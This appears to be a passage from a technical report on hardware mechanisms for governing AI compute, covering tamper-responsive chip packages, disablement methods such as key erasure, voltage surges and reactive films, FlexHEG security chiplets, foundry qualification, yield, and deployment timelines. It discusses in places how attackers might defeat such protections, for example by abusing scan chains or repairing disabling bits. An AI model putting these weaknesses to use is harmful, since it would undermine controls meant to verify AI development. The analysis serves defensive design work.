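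They consider smaller holes harmless in practice. A 300-micrometre hole several millimetres deep leaves no room to work, so they expect an attacker to need either several holes or one 3 to 6 mm wide to expose a chip inside the enclosure. That reasoning is weaker for a chip package, where the cover might be less than a millimetre from the die and a narrow, shallow hole could admit a laser beam or a fine probe. A package-sized version would therefore need a finer mesh. A metal cooler pressed against it might also disturb the capacitances that produce the key.

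The researchers evaluated 115 covers, attacked some of them and ran environmental tests. They aimed for protection comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, one level below the IBM module. The work is good evidence that ordinary factories can make an enclosure PUF, but the researchers designed it for security modules rather than for a device that gives off hundreds of watts.

### Responses to a break-in

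Erasing keys is the most mature response to tampering, because commercial hardware security modules already do it. On an accelerator, it would stop an attacker from signing false reports. To also stop the chip from computing, the designer has to make the chip depend on the erased data. O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing a key that the GPU needs to start, or the calibration values that its external connections need to work.

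Petrie and Aarne point out that if the chip needs only its firmware, an attacker who gets one unencrypted copy can use it on every opened chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Calibration values would be stronger if they differed from chip to chip, because the attacker would have to measure them on each one. But a state that obtained the manufacturer's tuning procedure could automate the measurements.

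Physical disablement avoids this problem, though none of the methods is as well established. The table compares them with erasure.

| Response | Change required | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Erase keys | Protected volatile memory | In commercial HSMs |
| Erase start-up or calibration data | A chip that can't run without the data | Proposed for accelerators |
| Set one-time-programmable (OTP) bits across the die | New circuits throughout the chip, plus stored energy | OTP memory is on sale, but the disabling circuit needs designing |
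| Apply excessive voltage | Capacitors connected to vulnerable circuits | Proposed for accelerators |
| Ignite a reactive film on the die | A new material and an igniter | Experimental |
| Release acid, or shatter the die with an expanding material | New materials in the package | Research |

For the third method, Petrie and colleagues would spread thousands or millions of OTP bits, preferably antifuses, across the chip and design circuits such as multipliers to stop working once nearby bits are set. An attacker would have to repair enough of them to recover useful performance, and the researchers ask whether an automated ion-beam tool could do that quickly. As with the security blocks in an embedded off-switch, having more bits makes the attack take longer, unless one shared wire controls all the bits and the attacker can cut it before an alarm.

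The capacitor method would store energy during normal operation and release it into critical circuits after a break-in. Petrie and Aarne favour it for retrofits because it needs no change to the main die. The capacitors would have to be inside the tamper-protected boundary, or an attacker could disconnect them first. A vendor would also need to show that the surge ruins the whole chip, since an accelerator with half its cores working would still be useful to an attacker.

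A reactive film such as nanothermite, a mixture of tiny particles that burns very hot, destroys the circuits more thoroughly. But it complicates manufacturing and could be a safety hazard, particularly in a building with thousands of chips.

All the physical methods need energy at the moment of attack. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) suggests a circuit that uses power to hold back the ignition and triggers it when power is lost, so an attacker would gain nothing by draining the battery. But an honest owner whose battery ran flat would permanently lose the accelerator. If the accelerator had lost only its keys, a vendor could restore it.

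### The FlexHEG design and security chiplets

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, combine a protective enclosure with the guarantee processor introduced earlier. The processor handles the accelerator's outside traffic, so it can inspect data and instructions, encrypt outgoing data, and block work that breaks an agreed rule. Its firmware would accept new rules only if enough authorised parties signed them. The enclosure prevents the owner from disconnecting the processor or feeding it false data.

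In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the circuits that detect and respond to tampering are separate from the guarantee processor. This is meant to stop anyone from triggering the response remotely, even by taking control of the processor's software. Without that separation, a stolen signing key might let an enemy destroy a country's accelerators from abroad.

Petrie and Aarne list several places for the processor, including the main die, a separate component on the circuit board, and a chiplet (a small die that shares a package with others). Building it into the main die protects it best. Signals that stay on the die are harder to alter, and because the same masks produce the processor and the rest of the chip, a thief can't divert unfinished chips before the factory adds the processor. But auditors would have to examine it as part of a large proprietary chip.

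A security chiplet would be easier to audit because it would be small and its maker could publish the whole design. Different accelerators could use the same chiplet. It could also be made on an older node, such as 22 nm, where TSMC already offers rewritable RRAM. This memory would hold a licence counter, which leading-edge logic dies can't easily contain.

The main die must still be designed not to work without its chiplet. Otherwise, an owner could obtain dies before assembly and package them without it. The two must therefore be paired, which requires the main die to have an identity and a way to check the chiplet's responses. An attacker could also target the connection between them, so the chiplet needs either a protected package or encrypted links.

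The chiplet's position determines how much data it has to handle. Between an H100's logic and its memory, it would have to handle about 3 terabytes per second without adding much delay, in one of the most crowded parts of the package. The links to other GPUs carry less than a third of that, and the PCIe connection carries about 128 gigabytes per second. But a chiplet on either of these outer links can't directly monitor traffic between the logic and the memory.

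Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to check some of the accelerator's calculations by repeating them. Keeping up with one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell GPU, the family that includes the B200, would take about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power. At the same efficiency, that would use about 6 of the B200's 1,200 watts. A chiplet made on an older node for its memory would use more power for the same work, so it might have to check less.

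One proposal is to put a guarantee processor in the memory stacks, since memory makers are already trying to add processors to them. It would have direct access to the data there, and every leading accelerator needs this kind of memory. But this would require the cooperation of the memory makers as well as the accelerator's designer.

#### Prototypes

The 2024 memo set a goal of convincing FlexHEG prototypes by the end of 2025. Its target for every component was technology readiness level 7, at which a prototype works in realistic conditions. The two demonstrators that the FlexHEG reports mention fall well short of a protected package. One monitors an accelerator's power use. The other uses off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, which is too little to include a current data-centre accelerator. Petrie and colleagues didn't intend this second demonstrator to meet their full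 security requirements.

Much of the ongoing research on enclosures concerns ones larger than a chip package. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), for example, uses radio waves to detect tampering across a whole system. None of the works discussed here reports a sealed package running at an accelerator's power.

Some of the missing tests don't require a chip company's help. O'Gara and colleagues suggest trying protections on FPGAs when accelerator designers won't cooperate. To test cooling, researchers could put a die-sized 700-watt heater under a sensing layer and measure the temperature and the rate of false alarms.

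## Foundry qualification and yield

A vendor with a working licence check, sensor or sealed package would still have to show that factories could make it in volume and that it would last. Companies test durability through qualification, stressing samples of a process, circuit block or package and counting the failures. Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, is a separate problem, because a sensor could pass every durability test and still be too expensive if fitting it ruined one accelerator in twenty.

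### Who has to approve a change

Many chip companies follow reliability standards from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018) allows a company to qualify products as a family if they use the same manufacturing process and design rules and have similar circuits. A new chip in a qualified family may need test samples from only one production lot, instead of the three normally needed for a new family.

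Licence checks and counters made from standard cells benefit from this rule, because the foundry has already qualified the transistors and wiring they use. The vendor must still test each new design for electrostatic discharge, latch-up (an unintended current path that can burn out a chip) and electrical performance. It would run those tests on a new accelerator even without a licence check.

Adding the same logic to an accelerator already on sale is a little harder. JEDEC says a minor change to a chip's logic may need only a functional check, but a major new circuit block typically requires requalification. A small usage counter might count as a minor change, but ten thousand security blocks spread over the die probably wouldn't.

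| Change | Who has to approve it | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check or counter in standard cells | Accelerator vendor | The normal tests for a new chip |
| OTP memory, custom PUF or sensor sold as a hard macro | Macro supplier, foundry and vendor | Test chips and measurements for that node |
| Mesh in existing metal layers | Vendor, and the foundry if the pattern breaks a design rule | Layout checks, plus reliability tests for any exception |
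| Film on the die or copper wire on its back | Foundry and vendor | Process qualification, then tests on finished chips |
| Sensing layer, sealed cover or security chiplet in the package | Packaging firm and vendor | Stress tests on assembled packages |

#### Hard macros

TSMC assesses hard macros through its TSMC9000 programme. According to TSMC's *IP Alliance*, the foundry reviews the layout and design margins before the supplier tapes out a test chip. For major blocks it also reviews the test chip's design. It then examines the supplier's measurements from typical silicon and from a split lot, a batch in which the factory pushes the process towards the edges of its normal range. Split lots matter particularly for timing monitors and PUFs, because both depend on small differences in transistor speed or strength.

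*Granite River Labs and TSMC Expand Agreement* (McLellan, 2014) lists seven steps in TSMC's qualification programme at that time, each more expensive than the last. The first three needed no silicon. The later ones included an audit by TSMC's test laboratory and, finally, a record of volume production. A supplier's announcement that a block has "passed" can therefore be based on anything from a design review to years of sales.

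The company proteanTecs, which sells circuits that monitor a chip's health, announced that its block for monitoring the links between dies had passed at the pre-silicon stage. The electronics trade publication I-Connect007 carries the company's separate claim that its monitoring system has worked on a customer's test chip at TSMC's 2 nm node. Both are supplier claims, but they are useful evidence for governance because these monitors resemble some tamper sensors, and a specialist supplier can evidently get such a block onto a leading node.

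The vendor still takes a risk when it puts an approved macro into an accelerator, because TSMC doesn't guarantee that a silicon-verified block will work in a particular design or reach a particular yield. *Is the role of test chips changing at advanced foundry nodes*, a blog post from the design-software company Cadence, warns that at 7 nm and 5 nm, variation across a large die causes problems that didn't matter on older nodes. A sensor that worked on a small test chip might need recalibrating in the corner of an 814 mm² accelerator.

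The qualification steps that TSMC describes publicly cover a macro's quality and reliability, but do not include attempts to defeat it. A macro used for a treaty would need a separate security evaluation, and the supplier might have to make another test chip if the evaluators required any change.

#### New layers, materials and packages

JEDEC's list of changes that typically require requalification covers most of the physical protections proposed for accelerators. It includes new die coatings, which would cover a reactive film, and changes to the back of the wafer or the thickness of the die, both of which the monitored copper wire needs. It also includes new encapsulation and any new combination of chip and package, so adding a security chiplet could require testing the whole package again, even if the chiplet had been on sale for years.

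A mesh drawn in the existing metal layers should avoid most of this. JEDEC doesn't count a change as major if it stays within the range already specified for the process. If the designer wants narrower wires or a different via, the foundry has to decide whether its existing data still apply.

As a rough measure of the difference, the standard's guidance on test selection recommends one type of test for a major circuit change and suggests considering five more. For a new package around a qualified chip, it recommends eleven and suggests considering another five, though some of these apply only to package types that accelerators don't use.

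The foundry has to qualify a new process before anyone tests a finished product. JEDEC's *Foundry Process Qualification Guidelines* (2014) divides this work into two levels. At Level 1, engineers look for wear in test structures, such as long wires or large areas of oxide. At Level 2, they test whether the process is reliable enough for its intended uses, sometimes by running a life test on a working trial chip. JEDEC has since split these guidelines into several documents, and *Foundry Process Qualification Guidelines* (2024) covers the trial chips.

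In 2024, TSMC's quality and reliability staff worked with its researchers on advanced logic and packaging from development through qualification. A new governance layer would need the same attention from the specialists who prepare each new generation. An accelerator company can ask for their time because it is a large customer, but a university group with a promising film can't expect it.

### The stress tests

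The table lists the main tests in the 2018 edition that would apply to an accelerator. Every sample has to pass, except in the electrostatic discharge test, which gives the chip a sensitivity rating.

| Test | Conditions | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| High-temperature operating life | Powered at maximum voltage, with the silicon at 125°C, for 1,000 hours | 3 lots of 77 |
| High-temperature storage | 150°C for 1,000 hours | 3 lots of 25 |
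| Temperature cycling | For example, 2,300 cycles between 0°C and 100°C | 3 lots of 25 |
| Humidity with voltage applied | 85°C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours, or 110°C for 264 hours | 3 lots of 25 |
| Electrostatic discharge | Two kinds of controlled shock | 3 for each kind |
| Latch-up | Excess voltage and current | 3 |

Heat speeds up ageing, so a short test at high temperature can simulate a longer period of use at a lower one. In JEDEC's worked example, 1,000 hours at 125°C simulates nine years at 55°C. The example assumes an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a measure of how strongly the ageing depends on temperature. At 0.4 electronvolts, the same test simulates only 1.4 years.

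Accelerators run hotter than 55°C. For silicon at 85°C, the test is equivalent to about 13 months of use under the 0.7-electronvolt formula, far less than the five years assumed for many of the licence schemes. A higher test voltage can make up some of the difference, and foundries also run separate wear tests on wafers. A supplier of a new sensor would have to do similar work for any material the sensor adds.

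Temperature cycling looks more reassuring. JEDEC converts cycles by the square of the temperature change, a rule that describes fatigue in solder joints, so 2,300 swings of 100°C are equivalent to 2,300 × (100/40)² = 14,375 swings of 40°C. That would cover almost eight a day for five years, which should be enough for an accelerator that heats up and cools down as jobs start and finish. A thin plastic sensing layer glued to a cooler could crack or peel according to a different rule, which would have to be measured.

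#### When the feature reacts to the test

Several of these tests are hard to run on a chip designed to respond to tampering. A sensor with fixed temperature and voltage limits may trigger as soon as the life test begins. If the response erases a key or destroys the circuits, the vendor learns nothing about the rest of the chip. Engineers can disable the response for the test, but they then need other samples to show that a chip with the response enabled also survives.

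A battery inside the package is even harder to qualify. The standard calls for preconditioning before the humidity and cycling tests, which imitates the heat of soldering a package to a board. Lead-free soldering reaches roughly 250°C, and few batteries would survive that or six weeks of storage at 150°C. Vendors could fit the battery after soldering, but the sensors would have no backup power until then. A reactive film would have to survive the same heat without igniting.

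JEDEC allows for unusual products. Its *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2022) advises against test conditions so severe that they cause failures themselves, and recommends that the company study the failure mechanism instead. This gives designers of tamper-responsive packages some freedom, but they have to write their own test plan and get their customers to accept it.

Memory that keeps data when the power is off needs additional tests. For rewritable memory, the 2018 edition calls for three lots of 77 devices to hold data at high temperature for 1,000 hours. Another three lots of 77 go through repeated writing, up to the rated number of cycles where time allows. The edition gives bake temperatures for flash-type and phase-change memory but none for MRAM, RRAM or antifuses, so a company storing a licence counter in one of those would have to justify its own conditions.

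A licence check can also fail by accepting invalid licences. A life test that supplies only valid licences would miss this fault, because the chip would still compute. JEDEC defines a failure as a part that no longer meets its specification, so the specification has to require the chip to refuse invalid licences, and engineers have to test for this both before and after the stress.

### What 231 parts can show

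Testing 77 chips from each of three lots gives a sample of 231. If a fraction *p* of all chips would fail the test, the chance that 231 randomly chosen chips all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>231</sup>, which is 9.8% at *p* = 1%. If none fail, this therefore shows with about 90% confidence that no more than 1% of all chips would fail. Sampling three lots makes it less likely that one unusually good batch hides a problem.

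A company that tests 668 parts may accept three failures and still meet the same 1% bound. JEDEC also permits one third of the usual sample for a single unique and expensive component, which might describe an accelerator. With 77 parts and no failures, the bound rises to about 3%.

These numbers have long been stable. Chen (2023), in slides for a NASA workshop on electronics, gives the same three lots of 77 from a 2012 edition. Vendors should still check them, because the current edition, JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2025), was published in August 2025 and its sample sizes could differ from those of 2018. The International Electrotechnical Commission also revised its version of the high-temperature life test in *Semiconductor devices* (2025).

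A 1% bound is weak protection for a large fleet, because it would allow 1,000 failures among 100,000 accelerators. JEDEC notes that companies usually need larger samples to project failure rates. To claim with even 60% confidence that no more than 100 chips per million will fail early, a company would have to test 9,163 parts without a failure.

The rate of false alarms from tamper sensors is even harder to bound this way. Testing 231 chips for 1,000 hours amounts to 26 chip-years. If no sensor gave a false alarm in that time, the true rate could still be one alarm per chip every 11 years, at 90% confidence, or about 8,700 a year across 100,000 accelerators. Demonstrating the target discussed earlier, one alarm per chip every 1,000 years, would take about 2,300 chips running for a year with no alarms. Running the chips hotter wouldn't shorten this test predictably, because the likely causes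 of false alarms include voltage dips and maintenance work as well as ageing.

Vendors could collect the evidence from customers' machines by shipping the sensors with their responses switched off and recording every alarm. At the target rate, 100,000 chips would produce about eight alarms a month, enough for a first estimate. The sensors would give little protection during the trial, and owners would later have to accept a signed update to switch the responses on.

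For PUFs, engineers can learn much more from 231 chips by counting wrong bits than by counting failed keys. A key that fails once in a trillion attempts will almost certainly not fail in the laboratory. Measuring the bit error rate before correction, at the start and end of the life test, shows how much of the safety margin ageing has used up.

### The cost of testing, and what foundries keep private

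The life, storage, cycling and humidity tests together need 456 accelerators, worth $13.7 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each, though the vendor pays only what they cost to make. Companies sometimes test more than the minimum. Analog Devices' *ADI PCN 13 0040 Rev Qual Summary* reports three lots of 77 for humidity and temperature cycling as well as for the life test. Equipment is another expense, because the laboratory has to power 231 accelerators, which draw about 160 kilowatts at 700 watts each, and hold each one at the right temperature.

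These sums are small compared with the $500 million that Blank gives for taping out a 3 nm chip, but they cover only a test that succeeds. If samples fail, the company has to find the cause, fix it and show that the fix works, which may require another test chip or a change to the assembly line. The 1,000-hour tests alone take six weeks each time.

JEDEC's family rule could spread the cost of qualifying a tamper-protected package over several products. Packages in a family can share a qualification if they have the same construction and differ only in size and number of connections. That favours one standard design for many accelerators over a different enclosure for each. However, the samples must come from the same factory and process as the products, so a second assembly plant would need its own evidence.

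Little evidence about actual projects is public. TSMC keeps its macro scores, production records and warnings of known problems on a customer portal. Dan Kochpatcharin, a TSMC manager quoted in AnandTech's *TSMC*, compares the service to a consumer guide, where buyers can see how many customers have taped out a block and put it into production. JEDEC's process guidelines set no pass or fail values, so a foundry and its customers agree on those between themselves. Suppliers such as eMemory announce when a memory has qualified on a node, but readers can learn little from those announcements about how long the work took or what it cost.

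A treaty authority would need better access to the reports than the public has. The vendor could share them under a confidentiality agreement, or the treaty parties could make disclosure a condition of approving a feature. Otherwise, the authority would rely on a block whose failure record only the vendor, supplier and foundry had seen.

### Yield on the logic die

A simple model of yield is *Y* = e<sup>−*AD*</sup>, where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. An H100 die has an area of 8.14 cm². If *D* is 0.1 per cm², the average die has 0.814 fatal defects, and the share with none is e<sup>−0.814</sup>, or 44.3%.

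If security blocks add 0.5% to the die area, the yield falls to 44.1%, a relative loss of 0.4%. Slightly fewer of the larger dies also fit on a wafer, which brings the total loss of good dies per wafer to about 0.9%. Designers could avoid the second loss by shrinking or removing something else.

The result doesn't depend much on the yield model. Real defects tend to cluster, so several may land on the same die and leave others with none. A common formula for clustered defects, with moderate clustering, gives a higher yield of 50.5% and a smaller relative loss of 0.3% from the security blocks' extra area. Even if the factory had twice as many defects, the loss would be only 0.8%.

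An added manufacturing step can easily ruin more dies than defects in the added area do. If the step ruins 1% of dies, it destroys ten of every 1,000 good ones, more than twice the loss from those defects. The next table compares several features, using assumed defect rates.

| Feature | Assumption | Good dies lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | 0.5% more area, 0.1 defects per cm² | 4 |
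| Security blocks on a poorer process | 0.5% more area, 0.2 defects per cm² | 8 |
| Additional wafer step | Ruins 1% of dies | 10 |
| Mesh over the whole die | 0.005 breaks or shorts per cm² | 40 |
| Mesh over 1 mm² | 0.005 breaks or shorts per cm² | 0.05 |

Meshes are unusually sensitive to defects because a single break sets off the alarm. The small mesh over a root of trust barely affects yield, which is another reason to prefer it.

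The copper wire on the back of the die has the same weakness. At the published prototype's spacing, covering an H100 would take about 33 metres of wire. To lose no more than 1% of dies to broken wire, a factory could allow only one break in every 3.2 kilometres. The prototype was a small chip, so it gives little indication of whether a factory could achieve that.

### Losses at packaging

A mistake during packaging destroys the logic die and also the interposer and several stacks of memory, which have already passed their own tests.

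Suppose, for illustration, that a good logic die costs $500 and the other parts and assembly cost $2,500. A wafer step that ruins 1% of dies would add about $5 to the cost of each accelerator sold, and the security blocks would add slightly less. A packaging step that ruins 1% of assembled accelerators would add about $30. If the vendor could have sold every accelerator for $30,000, it would lose an average of $300 in sales for each one it tried to make. None of these amounts would make an accelerator unaffordable, but a new step might begin with losses well above 1%.

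Yield also falls with each part added to a package. If each attachment succeeds 99.5% of the time, a package with seven parts has a yield of 96.6%. Adding a security chiplet as the eighth would reduce it to 96.1%.

Vendors limit these losses by testing dies before assembly. A security chiplet can be screened the same way, but a sensing layer or sealed cover cannot, because its final electrical pattern exists only once it is in place around the other parts. The assembler may also be unable to replace a faulty cover, and designing the cover so that a factory can remove it without damage might let an attacker remove it too.

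The factory must also decide when to arm the sensors. If it arms them early, ordinary handling could trigger a response and ruin a good accelerator. Waiting until after the final test avoids those losses but leaves the package unprotected while many people have access to it. Erasing a key is the safer response at this stage because the vendor can load a new one and test again.

### Repairing a chip that contains security blocks

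The simple model's 44.3% yield counts only defect-free dies. Vendors of real accelerators recover many defective dies by disabling faulty units and selling the chips with fewer active ones. Suppose 144 identical cores fill 80% of the die and the product needs only 132. The cores on a die would have an average total of 0.65 defects, so a die would almost never lose more than 12 cores. Only defects in the remaining 20% of the area would make the die unusable, so the yield would rise to about 85%.

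If a faulty security block stops its core, the vendor switches that core off and uses a spare. Blocks on functions that the whole chip needs, such as the internal network, give the most protection but usually have no spare. If all ten thousand blocks were placed on such functions, about 0.4% of otherwise good chips would contain a faulty one.

The harm depends on how the block fails. A block stuck open lets work pass without a licence, but the other 9,999 still enforce the limit, so the authority could safely accept a few such faults on each chip. A block stuck closed on the internal network could disable the whole accelerator.

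A designer could add a repair circuit that bypasses blocks stuck closed. The safest version would store only one block's address in fuses, so that it could not normally bypass a second. This would save nearly all of the affected chips, because only about eight in a million would have two faulty blocks. But the circuit would need a connection to every block, and an attacker who altered the part that compares addresses might be able to make every address match, bypassing all the blocks. That would create the shared weakness that thousands of separate blocks are meant to avoid. It therefore seems reasonable to leave the circuit out and scrap four chips in 1,000.

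Factory testing presents a similar problem even when every block works. Designers normally link a chip's registers into scan chains, which let a tester write a value into any register and read the result. If the chains included the registers that hold allowances, anyone with access to the chains could fill every allowance without a licence. Leaving those registers out would make faults harder to find, and the factory would have to test each block with signed licences, using ten thousand for every die.

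A vendor could use the scan chains during manufacture and then burn fuses that permanently disconnect them. Auditors would have to confirm that the fuses can't be bypassed and that the factory burns them on every chip. The vendor would also lose its best tool for finding out why an accelerator failed in a customer's data centre, and it needs that information to correct faults in the next production run.

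## How each kind of feature changes the lead time

A governance feature has two lead times, the time until the first chip with the feature ships and the time until such chips provide most of the computing power in use. The kind of feature mainly affects the first lead time. Once that chip ships, the remaining time depends on how fast vendors make new accelerators and how long the old ones stay useful.

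### A schedule for one accelerator

Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but Petrie and Aarne cite unnamed sources who say that a major change of architecture takes three years from design to rollout. There is better evidence for the last stage, from first samples to production shipments. Nvidia sent customers the first samples of its Rubin accelerator in February 2026, according to *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (Observer, 2026) places the first production shipments in the quarter that ended on 25 October, so that stage took between five and eight months.

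The schedule below fits those two facts. The other durations are assumptions, because foundries and vendors rarely publish them.

| Stage | Months from the start | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Written design and testing | 0 to 18 | Assumed |
| Physical layout and final checks, ending in tape-out | 12 to 20 | Assumed |
| Mask making | 20 to 21 | Assumed |
| First wafers | 21 to 25 | Assumed |
| Packaging and testing the first chips | 25 to 27 | Assumed |
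| Finding and fixing faults, then sending samples | 27 to 30 | Assumed |
| Production wafers and packaging | 30 to 36 | Assumed, but within Rubin's gap |
| First production shipments | 36 | Three years, from unnamed sources |

Hiring more engineers can shorten the design work but not the wafer processing, because the foundry has to build the layers one after another. The deadline for each point of entry therefore depends on the slow steps after it. The months in the next table are also assumptions.

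| Point of entry | Latest month to join | What happens if it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing hardware | None, if the chip has the necessary memory and counters | It goes into the next firmware release |
| Standard logic | 16, while the layout can still change | It needs a full mask set or waits for another product |
| Hard macro | 12 to reserve space, with test results by 20 | It needs a full mask set or waits for another product |
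| Mesh in existing metal layers | 14, before designers settle the power wiring | It needs a metal revision if its checking circuit is already on the die, or a full mask set if not |
| New material or package step | 30 for a wafer step, 34 for a package step, both already qualified | It delays the launch or waits for another product |

### What a late change costs

Suppose engineers find a fault in a governance feature at month 28, soon after the first packaged chips arrive. If they can fix it in firmware, the hardware schedule doesn't change, and the vendor can send the fix after selling the chips.

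A metal-layer revision might take two months, assuming one for layout work and one for masks. The new masks would be ready at month 30, just as production wafers start, so the revision would cause no delay. This works only if the designers left spare gates in the right places.

A full mask set might take three months to lay out and one month to make. If the vendor went straight into production, the accelerator would be two months late and the new version would be untested. Testing it first would add six months for wafers and packaging, making the accelerator eight months late.

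A new package for the same die might take 12 months to design and qualify, even with familiar materials. It would be ready at month 40, six months after production packaging should have begun.

The lost time would cost far more than the masks. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first production quarter, according to Observer, or more than $6 billion a month. At that rate, an eight-month delay would postpone over $50 billion in sales, about a hundred times Blank's figure for a 3 nm tape-out. The real loss would be smaller, because many customers would buy an older accelerator instead. But a vendor with a faulty licence check would still have a strong reason to disable it and ship on time, unless the law prevented this. Legal deadlines and security reviews could therefore add months that the engineering schedule leaves out.

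### Which products a feature could still join

Nvidia introduces a new architecture about every two years, with an update in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). Rubin arrived in 2026, its update, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027, and the next architecture, Feynman, is due in 2028. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, described an "annual cadence" of new systems when he launched Rubin, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026). That cadence includes updates as well as new architectures.

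If each chip generation takes three years to develop, Nvidia is working on several at once. If Rubin Ultra and Feynman both ship in October of their planned years, then in November 2026 Rubin Ultra would be at month 25 of development, with its first wafers finished, and Feynman would be at month 13, with its layout just begun.

Rubin Ultra could then take new firmware, but new logic would require a second mask set. Feynman could take a licence block until about February 2027, if the block were already written and tested. A block that still needed six months of work would be ready in May, too late for Feynman. It could go into a 2029 product at the earliest, or a 2030 product if the 2029 update reused Feynman's logic die.

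If a tamper-evident cover made from familiar materials takes 12 months to develop, work could start as late as August 2027 and still finish in time for Feynman's production packaging. But Feynman will have stacked dies, so engineers couldn't assume that a cover designed for Rubin would let out enough heat.

These dates may slip. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reports a rumour that the racks for Rubin Ultra would move from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, but Huang didn't address the rumour. A rack delay would give firmware teams, and perhaps packaging teams, more time, but it wouldn't help a designer change a die that had already taped out.

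Development may also get faster. Tom's Hardware infers that Nvidia has cut its development cycle for CPUs from four years to two. If Nvidia did the same for accelerators, a feature could reach customers sooner, but macro suppliers would have less time to prepare blocks for each node.

A rule for all leading accelerators would take longer to implement than a rule for Nvidia alone. Google sells time on its own chips and Microsoft has also designed one, and each company has its own schedule. The feature would not be in every new accelerator until the last company had taped out a design that includes it.

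### One accelerator in three versions

Consider the same accelerator with three levels of protection. The first version has only a licence block made from standard cells, the second adds a new OTP or PUF macro, and the third adds a protected package. All the durations are assumptions:

- The licence block takes six months to write and test.
- The macro takes 16 months: six for design, six to make a test chip, and four for measurements and stress tests.
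- The package takes 39 months: 18 for research on sensing and cooling, six for prototypes, nine for qualification and attack tests, and six to set up the production line.

| Version | Latest start without delaying the chip | First shipments if work starts at month 0 | First shipments after a serious setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence block only | Month 10 | Month 36 | Month 44, if a flaw requires new masks and testing |
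| With a new macro | Month 4 | Month 36 | Month 44, if the test chip fails and another takes 12 months |
| With a protected package | Five months before the design begins | Month 41 | Month 59, if the research takes 36 months |

The macro adds nothing to the schedule if the first test chip works, because its supplier can develop it while the vendor designs the rest of the accelerator. The supplier has to give the vendor its dimensions and connections early, so that the vendor can leave space for it in the layout. If the foundry already offers a suitable macro on that node, the 16 months are not needed.

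The package research can also run in parallel. But if the accelerator is to depend on data that the package erases during an attack, designers have to build that dependence into the die by about month 16, long before the package is ready. Otherwise, a protected package added later could show that somebody had opened it, but the accelerator inside might still work.

The wait for a suitable product can affect the lead time more than the work on the feature does. If the vendor orders a licence block when a design is ten months old, the first chips with the block ship 26 months later. If the design is 11 months old, it is too late to add the block. A vendor that starts a new logic die only every two years then begins the next design 13 months later and ships it 36 months after that, or 49 months after the order. Ordering one month later therefore adds almost two years to the lead time.

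### What the published estimates measure

Petrie's one-year estimate for firmware licensing, made in 2024, assumes that the chips already have the necessary security features. He thought the changes were probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a licence check doesn't have to recognise what kind of work a chip is doing. He expected a more secure version built into new chips to take two to four years. Both versions could use the same licences, so an authority could start with firmware and keep its approval system when the new chips arrived.

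Making the hardware secure enough to resist tampering is harder, and CNAS estimates that it would take 18 months to four years. That estimate assumes a serious effort by leading chip companies and doesn't include the time to replace older chips. Ansari, citing the same report, adds four years for widespread deployment, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

A forecasting blog post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, interprets the CNAS report as allowing four to eight years for full tamper-proofing. If that is right, the shorter range covers a lower level of protection. The post subtracts about a year for recent progress, then adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres, which gives six to 12 years from early 2026.

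Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated hardware would take one to four years to reach all leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. The total of 3.7 to 7.9 years runs from when a manufacturer starts active work, so each year of delay in starting makes the end date a year later.

They also expect that an outside project could deploy a FlexHEG system in two to four years by adding firmware or parts to existing accelerators, if integration proved straightforward. That is longer than Petrie's year for licensing because the project would also have to check automatically what the accelerators were computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to three years for a simpler retrofit, a processor that reports a chip's location from inside a tamper-proof enclosure.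 Development would take one to two years, and production and fitting another year. The processor can be much slower and simpler than an accelerator, so factories could make many of them quickly.

| Estimate | What it covers | Years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie | Firmware licensing | Up to 1 | Existing chips have the right security features |
| Petrie | Hardware licensing in new chips | 2 to 4 | Vendors integrate it |
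| CNAS | Development of hardened features | 1.5 to 4 | Leading firms make a serious effort |
| Ansari | Development and widespread deployment | 5.5 to 8 | Deployment starts after development |
| Petrie and Aarne | Integrated hardware, until it displaces older chips | 3.7 to 7.9 | Computing power keeps growing at its recent rate |
| Petrie and Aarne | Firmware or retrofit by an outside project | 2 to 4 | Integration is straightforward |
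| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Location processor and enclosure on existing chips | 2 to 3 | Inspectors can find and reach the chips |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-proof hardware at major data centres | 6 to 12 | Ample funding and help from chip companies |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Petrie's figure for new hardware, Ansari's total and the blog post all draw on the CNAS report, and none of them describes a completed project. The worked example is no more certain, but it shows which assumptions matter. For instance, extending the package research from 18 to 36 months also delays the first shipments by 18 months.

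Petrie and Aarne also estimate the labour. Their outside project has four parts:

| Part of the project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 |
| Analysing existing processors and designing a trustworthy new one | 12 to 44 |
| Recording what the accelerators compute | About 24 |
| Checking those records against agreed rules | 4 to 14 or more |

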